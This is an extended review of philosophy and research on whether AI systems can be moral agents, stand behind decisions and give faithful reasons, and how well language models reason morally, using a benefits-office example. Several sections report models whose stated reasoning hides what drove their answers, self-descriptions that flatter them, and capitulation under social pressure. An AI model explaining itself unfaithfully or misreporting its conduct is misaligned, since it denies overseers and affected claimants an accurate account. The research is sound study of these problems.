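Semler's thesis concludes that existing systems are not moral agents. She argues that they lack mental states and so cannot act intentionally. Even if they could, she thinks, they would be responding to the wrong kind of reason. Her main example is ChatGPT, whose developers trained it partly on human feedback. People ranked alternative answers, and the developers fitted a second model to predict those rankings. They then trained ChatGPT further to produce answers that the second model scored highly. So when ChatGPT declines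 to produce something sexist, she says, it does so because it predicts that people would rank the refusal well. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, it would have given those. She compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him, which is not a moral reason.

The man is thinking about the women's reaction, and the comparison assumes that the model likewise represents people's rankings, or aims at them, whenever it answers. The description of the training establishes only that those rankings shaped the model. Human values also depend on how other people rewarded us. JoJo would have been kinder with a different father, and a kind man raised by JoJo's father might have become a tyrant, but we don't conclude that kind people are only ever predicting their parents' approval. Semler anticipates the comparison with children.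 She says that they too learn from praise and scolding but become able to reflect critically on the principles they have learned, and she sees no sign that pattern recognition and human feedback give a system that ability.

That is the right place to look, but it means testing each system, and her evidence comes from models of 2022 to 2024. She also points out that a model can give a moral reason in its answer even if that reason did not affect the answer. People also often make up their justifications afterwards. So a well-written paragraph from the welfare office's model about the woman's danger is weak evidence that her danger changed the recommendation. It would be stronger evidence if the recommendation changed back when someone deleted only the mention of her danger from the file.

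## Can a learning system stand behind its decisions?

Suppose a caseworker stops a claimant's benefit because the claimant has moved three times in two years. By giving that reason, the caseworker commits herself to defending it if someone challenges it, applying it to the next claimant who has moved as often, and giving it up if it turns out to be a bad one. Several philosophers think software cannot take on such commitments. Their arguments don't seem to depend on whether software feels anything, so they could succeed even if Semler is right that a moral agent need not be conscious.

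### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes the case against language models in particular:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Committing oneself requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard an action as one's own.
3. An agent with both has the kind of free will that responsibility needs.
4. Language models have neither.
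5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first premise explains why we blame someone who lies to us but not someone who knocks us over during an epileptic seizure. The second distinguishes two ways of being about something. A thermometer that reads 22°C seems to be about the room's temperature, but only because people read it that way, which is called derived intentionality. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because the thought means something to the person who has it. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. Because people regard their actions as their own, they can later see whether they kept their promises, and stand by them or disown them.

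The title refers to how language models produce text, one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. Suppose a model has read the woman's file and must answer in one word, and it gives "pay" a probability of 70% and "stop" 30%. If the software draws at random in those proportions, about 30 of every 100 identical runs will stop her benefit. Keshet argues that a random draw does not make anybody the author of the result, even though it may look as if the model could have chosen either way.

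That seems right, but the random draw isn't essential. An operator can set the software to always take the most probable token, and then it will pay her on every run. If anything in the process counts as a decision, it happened in the calculation that made "pay" more probable than "stop". The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, which concerns that calculation.

Keshet supports this claim with two older arguments. John Searle argued in 1980 that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough to understand them. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols get their meaning from whoever interprets them. Some models also take in images and sound, but Keshet cites evidence that text still dominates what they produce.

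He also appeals to training, which he describes as learning to predict the next token of human text, with no sampling involved. This leaves out the later training with rewards, in which the model samples its own answers, as *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. This later training doesn't show that a model understands anything, but it does mean that we can't settle what a model is doing by pointing out that it learned to imitate text.

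### Causes, reasons and ownership

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. The belief that it is raining, for example, is roughly the state that rain on the window produces and that makes people look for an umbrella. If states inside a model played the right roles, they would be beliefs and intentions too. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. Functionalists need not disagree, because they care about what happens between input and output. They can accept that a giant table of prepared answers believes nothing.

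So Keshet needs something that could be missing even when the inner organisation is right. If "meaning something to the system" is a matter of experience, his argument isn't independent of Véliz's after all. Otherwise, it's hard to say what we should look for. Keshet doesn't settle this, because he stays neutral on what intentionality consists of.

Compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if everything has a cause, point out that human choices have causes too. The caseworker's decision depends on her upbringing, her training and perhaps how badly she slept, and a neuroscientist could in principle describe it without mentioning a reason. Compatibilists think she may still act freely if the decision came about in the right way, for instance through a process that responds to reasons.

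Keshet accepts this account of freedom but says models fail its test because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern their outputs. However, both could govern a model's outputs, just as the caseworker responds to reasons even though chemistry governs her neurons. Whether a model responds to reasons depends on how well its answers reflect good reasons rather than bad ones.

Keshet has a better point about consistency. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, uses Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication to argue similarly that chatbots adapt to what users type but do not reflect on norms and change their conduct accordingly. People also contradict themselves, but others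 who remember what they said can hold them to it. Pres and colleagues attribute many inconsistencies in models to developers scoring each answer separately, so that training does not directly penalise two answers for conflicting. If that is the cause, the fault is in a training method that developers could change.

Some evidence bears on whether models treat their outputs as their own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a language model tended to keep an earlier answer when it could see it. This tendency disappeared when the experimenters attributed the answer to a different model. In that case, the model being tested changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the earlier one visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

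*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes experiments with games in which a model is supposed to have made a secret choice. If the choice was not in the text given to the model, there was no particular choice to recover. Once sampling had picked one and the experimenters had added it to the history, the model's later preference followed it in about 99% of branches. The model's explanations also followed the choice, so they were not evidence of what had produced it.

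*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether fifteen models would stand by their choice of the better of two responses. When told calmly that they had picked the other response, nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials. Under explicit social pressure, the median model gave way in 91.4% of trials. Many of these models are small or old, so current ones may do better.

Together, these results suggest that a model can maintain a choice over time, which is a weak form of ownership. Commitment requires more than this, because a committed caseworker gives up her decision when she hears a good reason, but not merely because somebody insists.

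### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) apply the idea of commitment to what machines appear to tell us. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an act of taking responsibility for it. A speaker who says that a pipe is made wholly of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. She should also be ready to give her grounds and to act accordingly. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but is not about to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has the words right but can't really mean them.

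Most writers on the subject think that machines cannot be morally responsible for anything. If they are right, and if asserting something means taking responsibility for it, then machines cannot assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady compare the words "this claim is probably wrong" on a caseworker's screen to the squawk of a parrot trained to produce "That is red" in front of red things, rather than to testimony from a colleague. A reliable parrot's squawk lets us infer that something red is nearby, just as a photocell might, but the parrot has not made a claim that it could defend or be held to. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that either a person vouches for a machine's output or the output is worthless as evidence.

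Calling a machine's output "worthless" seems too strong, since a smoke alarm gives people a reason to leave a building even if they have no idea who made it. Sparrow and Flenady would answer that somebody, perhaps the manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for a machine before we meet it. If I instead trust the parrot because I have watched it for a month, I must answer for that inference. So their claim is best understood as saying that responsibility always falls on a person, however much information the output carries. This claim is weaker than it first appears, but it still matters in a welfare office, which has to justify its decisions to other people.

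A person can vouch for a machine without understanding everything inside it. It may be enough that her peers trust her judgement and she has observed over time that the machine is reliable. But if a claimant disputes the result, citing the machine's output is only an excuse, and she must still give a justification.

Reliability is not always enough either. When police use predictions to justify arrests in a minority community they have long over-policed, someone has to defend that use as well as the predictions' accuracy. Sparrow and Flenady think we can hide the gap but never close it, because a community can later decide that it was wrong to rely on a system, much as a court can depart from an earlier judgment.

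Different people may vouch for different things. A vendor might vouch for a fraud model's error rate, and a director for the policy of using it, but neither has vouched for the statement that this particular woman's claim is wrong. In the hypothetical office whose model flagged 650 claims, only 160 of those claims were wrong, so even an honest guarantee of the model's performance would not justify stopping anyone's benefit without someone looking at that person's case. If the office named a caseworker as responsible but gave her no means of checking the output, it would be holding her to a claim she was never in a position to make.

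The argument assumes that machines can't be responsible and doesn't try to prove it. Sparrow and Flenady believe it because, they argue, we tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices, and we would not know what it meant to call something like a filing cabinet remorseful. But they say the testimony gap follows from any view on which machines are not responsible. A reader who thinks some future machine could be responsible can accept their account of assertion and conclude that such a machine could testify.

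They also suggest that a machine's grasp of a concept does not extend to action. For example, ChatGPT could report that a red thing is not green, but it could not stop at a red light. This argument is less convincing for an agent that writes that a claim is urgent and then moves it to the front of the queue. But if the agent failed to move the claim, we would still have to ask who was responsible.

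### Are people any less opaque?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that people do not meet. People often decide on a hunch and then sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision. We still accept their explanations in terms of what they believed and wanted, without asking what their neurons were doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should be enough for algorithms, and that demanding to see a system's "architectural innards" asks for more than is necessary or helpful.

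People can give unreliable explanations of their own choices. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but none mentioned position when explaining their preference. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice and explained a choice they had not made, an effect known as choice blindness. Wu used the same method with 50 people judging AI-written answers, and they missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the factually wrong answer as specific and accurate.

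Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people may be as opaque as learning systems but denies that this matters. People are all opaque in much the same way, and we have long experience of the mistakes and prejudices this hides. Learning systems differ from each other and change quickly, so they may discriminate in ways nobody knows to look for. This is a good reason to examine them more closely, but Hill acknowledges that it would no longer apply if they became stable and familiar enough.

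Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, finds a difference between people and AI systems in what happens after they give reasons. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, when the real cause was that she disliked his photograph. She is now under some pressure to make her stated reason true. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. People learn from childhood to fit their conduct to the reasons they give, so a reason that did not cause the first decision may well help to cause the next. Philosophers call this mindshaping. It makes giving reasons partly a way of governing oneself, and makes people easier to predict.

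Follow-up studies of choice blindness give him some support. When experimenters swapped the photographs people had chosen, those people later tended to choose the face they had defended instead of the one they had first picked. In Thomas Strandberg and colleagues' study of political attitudes, false feedback about people's own answers changed their views, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

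In the systems Peters had in mind, a complex model made the decision, and a separate program produced a simple approximation of that model as the explanation. If the model predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, and ethnicity is correlated with age in the records, the program may report that age was the reason. That report will stay wrong until a person corrects it, because the explaining program has no influence on the model that decides.

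Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason, and he concedes that people often fail to do what they said they would. Part of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He takes the fact that people are rarely accused of inconsistency as evidence that they mostly live up to their stated reasons. But a claimant who sees one letter about one decision can't tell whether the caseworker applied the same reason to anyone else. Mindshaping should work best where colleagues or courts compare many decisions by the same person, and Peters expects a stronger effect where there is regular social feedback.

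### When the reasons come before the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same program therefore produces both the reasons and the decision, and the reasons can affect the decision, so Peters's contrast no longer obviously applies. It matters, though, whether the reasons actually do affect the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which the facts of a case can influence the answer. When the reasoning is faithful, they do so through the written text. Otherwise they can influence the answer directly, and the text may be sensible and even agree with the answer without having produced it.

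Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it when the hint affects the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. It also cites evidence that these models are more faithful than models not trained to reason. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but in other cases the model keeps writing long after its answer is settled. An office should therefore trust the stated reasoning least in cases that are easy for the model, and a case can be easy because the model has learned a crude shortcut.

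A different approach is to ask whether explanations help anyone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions about such things as heart disease, employees likely to leave, and moral dilemmas. Other models then predicted how each one would answer a slightly different question, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

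$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain information about the model that the other explanations lack.

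But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all the predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, on the principle that one should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it contradicted that principle by choosing to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. We would expect a person who did this to explain the inconsistency.

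General statements about conduct are less accurate. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how twelve models behaved in nine kinds of test, including how often they abandoned a correct answer when challenged, and asked each model to predict its own rates. They then asked the same questions about capable AI agents in general. The figures below are correlations between these predictions and the model's actual behaviour, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

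| What the models saw | Answers about itself | Answers about AI in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A model's description of itself is mostly a theory of how AI systems behave, and not an especially good one. Averaging the measured behaviour of other models gave a correlation of 0.53. Questions about the model itself also produced more flattering answers than the same questions about AI in general, with lower estimates of harmful behaviour. Frontier models were no better at describing themselves.

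These two studies are compatible, because explaining one answer is different from describing one's conduct in general. But Peters's argument needs the general description. If a caseworker says "I don't hold a change of address against anyone", other people can hold her to it. Blandfort and Pawar found this sort of statement nearly useless when it came from a model.

Developers may be able to train a model so that its stated rules match its behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which a model states a rule for some class of requests and separately answers a request from that class. A judge scores whether the answer fits the rule, and training rewards a good fit. Developers can use the method to change either the rule or the behaviour. Changing the rules let an auditing model that saw only those rules predict 92% of refusals correctly, up from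 36%. Changing the behaviour cut failures on a standard test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%.

That is close to the feedback that Peters said was missing, so its absence seems to be a limitation of the systems he discussed rather than of software in general. But the recruiter regulates herself. She notices a gap between her words and her conduct, or a colleague points it out, and she closes it. With this method, the developers decide whether there is a gap and whether to change the model's words or its conduct. A consistent model might also follow a terrible rule. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". It would describe its own behaviour accurately but wouldn't be very useful.

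### The argument from sanctions

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, distinguish human officials from AI systems by what they have to lose. A government office can rely on its staff partly because they want to keep their jobs, earn promotion and stay out of prison. An official cannot switch off her fear of dismissal before a disciplinary hearing, so the threat of a hearing can influence what she does now. She can also understand rules and argue about them. Some social animals also have lasting aversions, and some AI systems can arguably understand a text, but Schmitz and Bryson think only adult humans combine the two in the way an institution needs.

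Developers can build software that responds to rewards and penalties, but they can just as easily make it stop responding. Developers, operators and hackers can all edit or replace whatever memory a penalty left behind. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that digital systems cannot be moral agents, without settling whether such systems are conscious. Floridi and Sanders had proposed modifying, isolating or deleting artificial agents that do harm. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this is no more a punishment than swatting a fly is. A program need not have a concept of deletion or fear it.

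The argument is stronger on accountability than on moral agency. Penalties would have little effect on an official on her last day before retirement if she had a secure pension and no fear of what her colleagues thought. A claimant could still fairly demand that she justify her decision. She would still be answerable, so the fact that penalties don't work on software can't by itself show that software isn't answerable.

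Whether a learning system can stand behind its decisions also depends on how people build it. Schmitz and Bryson consider a machine whose motives nobody could alter and argue that it would still be unsuitable for government. Such machines would not be roughly equal in power to the people around them, as officials are to each other, and they would lack the variety of outlook that helps a civil service resist bad orders. These are reasons not to employ the machine, but they do not show that it could not be a moral agent.

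The most serious objection is that even if penalties don't work on software, we may have no reason to want them to. Schmitz and Bryson assume that the purpose of holding anyone responsible is to maintain or improve society. A penalty does this indirectly, by giving an official a reason to be more careful next time, and it often fails. Engineers can change a model directly, as the drop in harmful answers from 15.0% to 0.5% shows. If we want better decisions, being easy to edit looks like an advantage, and we may punish people partly because we can't edit them.

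The best reply is that a model depends on people to correct it. Someone has to notice the wrong decisions, be willing to pay for the repair and judge whether it has worked. If the vendor gets the same fee either way and nobody at the benefits office risks anything, the model may go on stopping the wrong people's benefits for years, even if it would be easy to fix. A correction is also easy to undo. An official will probably remember a disciplinary hearing in her next job, but a vendor can restore the uncorrected version of a model in an afternoon, and the claimants may never find out.

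## How well do current AI systems reason about moral questions?

Suppose two language models read the file of a claimant who moved three times to escape a violent partner, and both recommend paying her. The first does so because she was in danger. The second does so because her file mentions children, and it recommends payment for almost any file that does. An evaluation that scores only the recommendations would give both models full marks.

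This difference is the subject of *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* in 2026. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that moral performance is giving morally appropriate answers, while moral competence is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. The terms come from Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from the use of it on particular occasions (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026). We usually assume that people perform well because they are competent, but Haas and colleagues worry that a model's good performance may have some other explanation. They call this the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before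 Moral Content* (2026) describes as imitating the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath.

Testing moral competence is difficult partly because models have been trained on most existing moral puzzles and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions, and they offer one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. A good test would also vary the details of each case to check that a model's answer changes only with the morally relevant ones. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but fine when planning a surprise party, while it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Moral norms also differ between cultures, so there may be no single set of correct answers.

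May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Some writers also use the term in a more demanding sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which no test of reasoning could fully establish. Researchers can test for competence in the roadmap's narrower sense, which is close to what Semler calls reasons-responsiveness.

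### People's ratings of moral advice

According to May, recent studies found that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) cite a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. These results are about performance, so a model that had only learned what good advice sounds like might do as well.

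*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral reasoning of people and AI models on twelve short cases. Seth Lazar, one of the researchers, describes the experiment in a later essay, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* For each case, people and models listed the morally relevant facts, said what reasons those facts gave, and argued for a conclusion. Judges who did not know who had written each analysis rated the models' work at least as highly as the people's. But the models tended to do worse when the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases. Twelve cases is a small sample, and Lazar acknowledges that raters often respond to length and style.

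Lazar's group then generated 1,000 cases and added three kinds of distraction. This time models identified much the same morally relevant facts with or without the distractions. A very small model did badly on the noisy cases, so the test can detect some failures, though Lazar admits it may be too easy to reveal differences between the better models. Zhu and Lazar also cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, which found that incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The two findings are compatible, because a model can list the right facts and still give weight to the wrong ones when it decides.

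### Grading the reasoning

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus too much on whether models match human judgements. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, grades the reasoning instead. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas, 500 of them public. For each dilemma, philosophers listed what a good analysis should do, such as identifying everyone the decision affects. The criteria carry different weights, and a second model decides whether the analysis meets each one. Strong models scored only about 60% to 75%, which seemed to show that their moral reasoning was weak.

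Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything that might matter, while the models wrote an analysis, which can reasonably leave things out. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists too, and checked how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered on 100 cases.

| Model | Score for its own analysis | Share of the philosophers' criteria its list covered |
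|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of what matters morally in these cases. That may be right, but it is odd that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covers more of it than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model could cover a good deal in a list just by mentioning harm, consent, honesty and fairness every time, whereas a caseworker has to see which of these matters in a particular case. The written analyses are closer to the caseworker's task, and the larger models do much better on them than the small ones.

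The models also raised points that the philosophers had missed. On 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. But 2,559 of the models' points concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Without that category for both groups, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers made slightly more points than the models, 917 to 878.

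Zhu and Lazar also think many of the philosophers' criteria were unfairly specific. Some combined two requirements, as in "suitable and humane". Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general, and a second model reviewed the changes. This altered 44% of the 11,450 criteria and raised the average score of thirteen models from 70.9 to 89.3. It also narrowed the differences between the models' scores. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either a small model can already do nearly everything the benchmark tests, or the rewritten criteria are no longer demanding.

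The reanalysis undermines the original negative finding. Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody had people write analyses under the same conditions, so it is unknown whether 60% is better or worse than a human would do. They also accept that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

### When the wording changes the answer

Researchers can also test competence by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

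*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In one scenario, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if told to, and the question is whether to tell them. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless someone intervenes, and the question is whether to intervene. Anyone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes and then no, and anyone who thinks it should live will answer the reverse. Answering no both times spares the deer in the first version but lets the friend kill it in the second. Lee and colleagues count that as omission bias, and two yeses as action bias.

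They tested eight models on 218 such pairs. Omission bias ranged from 6.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B, and within each family the larger model showed less. Gemini's low figure is a little misleading, because the model answered yes to both questions in another 22.7% of pairs. Llama 3.1 70B showed more omission bias (11.0%) but was consistent in 84.4% of pairs, against Gemini's 71.0%. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering helped, though it sometimes replaced omission bias with action bias.

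These rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary mix of cases. Lee and colleagues chose scenarios that divided five simulated philosophers, each prompted to follow a different moral theory. The average rate was about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample from the full set. Most of the models are also small or old.

Answering no both times isn't always a mistake, either. Someone might think that the deer is the friend's business and leave him to it. That is harder to defend in a welfare office. If a model advises against stopping a running payment and also against restarting it once it has stopped, the claimant's income depends on whether the payment happened to be running when the model was consulted. People have omission bias too, but according to Lee and colleagues, a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder found it stronger in language models.

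In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested more recent models to find out what biases their answers. He ran 1.35 million trials with twenty dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. A model that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?". If it answers no to both, the cause may be a bias toward the word "no", toward the last option listed, or toward rejecting whatever is proposed. Huang varied these factors separately. His scale runs from −1 for a model that always answers no to +1 for one that always answers yes, with 0 for a model unaffected by the wording.

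Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, scored −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position, with no clear sign that the model favoured rejection itself. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary check. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced everything else, he found a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. Turning on reasoning reduced some of these effects but not others. The effects were largest in dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, which are also where an office would most want careful judgement.

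Huang then let the models state their decisions in their own words and had judge models from two different families record them. The judge models both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and they never recorded opposite decisions for the same answer. The decisions also agreed well with the models' numerical ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Much of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from forcing a judgement into a yes or a no, and an office could avoid some of it by letting models answer in their own words. A steady judgement may still rest on the wrong considerations, as it does in the imagined model that pays anyone with children.

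### Looking inside the model

In *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) look at a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They argue that democratic life depends on people understanding themselves through their roles, responsibilities, relationships and shared purposes. A teacher's instruction, for instance, has a different standing from a student's request. They suspect that language models treat both merely as advice.

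The researchers use a method called representation engineering, which begins with pairs of prompts that differ in one word. Each prompt describes an everyday situation, such as a child falling over in a park, and tells the model to respond as a "communal" person or as an "independent" one. The researchers record the numbers inside the model and find the direction in which the two sets differ most consistently. They then give the model 35 new situations without either word, such as being asked to keep quiet about something that others may need to know, and measure where its internal numbers fall along that direction. A score of 0 means that they resemble those from the "independent" responses, and 1 means that they resemble those from the "communal" responses. Noise and extrapolation can push scores slightly outside that range.

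| Civic word, against "independent" | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role ("communal") | −0.047 | 0.008 | −0.039 |
| Purpose ("collaborative") | 0.146 | 0.088 | 0.334 |
| Responsibility ("obligated") | 0.219 | 0.052 | −0.176 |
| Relationship ("accountable") | 0.810 | 0.326 | 0.801 |
| *Honesty, against dishonesty* | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.905 |

Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that developers have trained these models to be honest but neglected civic life. In everyday situations, the models' activity does seem closer to the "independent" responses on three of the four concepts. The result for role barely changed when the researchers replaced "communal" with "embedded" in a related comparison.

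It is much less clear that this is a democratic deficit. Dishonesty is the opposite of honesty and usually a fault, but independence is neither the opposite of civic responsibility nor a fault, so there is no reason to expect similar scores. "Communal" is also a strange stand-in for having a role, since part of a judge's role is to be independent. The situations deliberately leave out institutions, so they can't show what happens when a model reads a benefit claim and a caseworker's instructions.

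The claim about training has problems too. Ceresa and Ceresa say that honesty improved between Llama 2 and Llama 3 while civic structure did not. Their own results are mixed. Responsibility fell, purpose rose, and role rose from 0.082 to 0.376 when they compared "communal" with "individual" instead. They did not retrain a model to see what caused these changes, or alter the direction they had found to see whether the model's answers changed. They acknowledge that the study measures representations, not behaviour. All three models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date for current systems. The method could be more informative if someone applied it to a recent model working on real cases.

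### Brophy's ten criteria

The philosopher Matthew Brophy thinks we should worry less about what happens inside language models. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) assumes that they are not moral agents and have no real moral understanding. He gives ten criteria they would have to meet for people to use them responsibly anyway.

| Criterion | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Act within the range that people can ethically defend |
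| Context sensitivity | Notice the relevant features of a situation and adjust to them |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a stated set of values and resist biases in its data |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement and its own limits |
| Systemic resilience | Go on behaving well under attack or strain |
| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds to rely on it, judged by the other criteria |
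| Corrigibility | Change reliably when people correct it |
| Partial transparency | Give people useful insight into its decisions |
| Functional autonomy | Handle difficult tasks without constant supervision |
| Moral imagination | Respond well to new problems, and criticise bad norms |

His main example is a driverless bus run by a language model. It has to wait longer for a passenger in a wheelchair, tell a playful shove from an assault, and resist a hijacker who types instructions into it. Fixed rules would be a poor way to distinguish the shove from an assault. A regulator could test the bus on many such situations without knowing how it reaches its decisions.

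Brophy expects the complaint that this is only moral fakery. He replies that he would accept an actor who merely played a virtuous person, provided the actor reliably did what a virtuous person would do. This is a good answer if we can establish that reliability. But nobody can test a self-driving bus in every situation it will meet, so we need some reason to think it will behave as well in the untested ones. Haas and colleagues want to test for competence partly because they think it is the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. A bus that waits because it detects that someone needs more time will probably also wait for a passenger on crutches, while one that has only learned to recognise wheelchairs may not.

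Partial transparency is the weakest of the ten. Brophy allows "sound confabulation", a well-reasoned justification that the system produces after the decision and that may not reflect what caused it. He points out that people do this too. Such a justification might help a bus company discuss what the bus should have done. But a claimant who appeals against a refusal needs to know whether her address counted against her, and a well-reasoned justification that cites other reasons could hide that it did.

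Some of the criteria also conflict. Brophy wants a system that accepts correction but can also criticise unjust norms. Huckleberry Finn fails to criticise them, since he believes he is doing wrong when he helps Jim escape from slavery. If the system's owners hold an unjust norm, they will see its criticism as an error to correct, and the list has no rule for deciding whose judgement should prevail.

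### The judgement developers say they want

Anthropic uses a written constitution to help train its Claude models. Lazar describes the first version as an eclectic set of principles, which Anthropic later replaced with a much longer document meant to shape Claude's character. He prefers shaping character because an agent that can use many kinds of software will face far more situations than any list of rules could cover. He thinks character should carry over to situations nobody foresaw.

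OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Lazar, writing before the latest revision, found OpenAI's approach more legalistic and thought it made models too deferential to rules. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first, and means that models should serve what people value, usually taking instructions as the best guide to it, but within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI gives a reason similar to Lazar's, that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to train models on why the principles matter.

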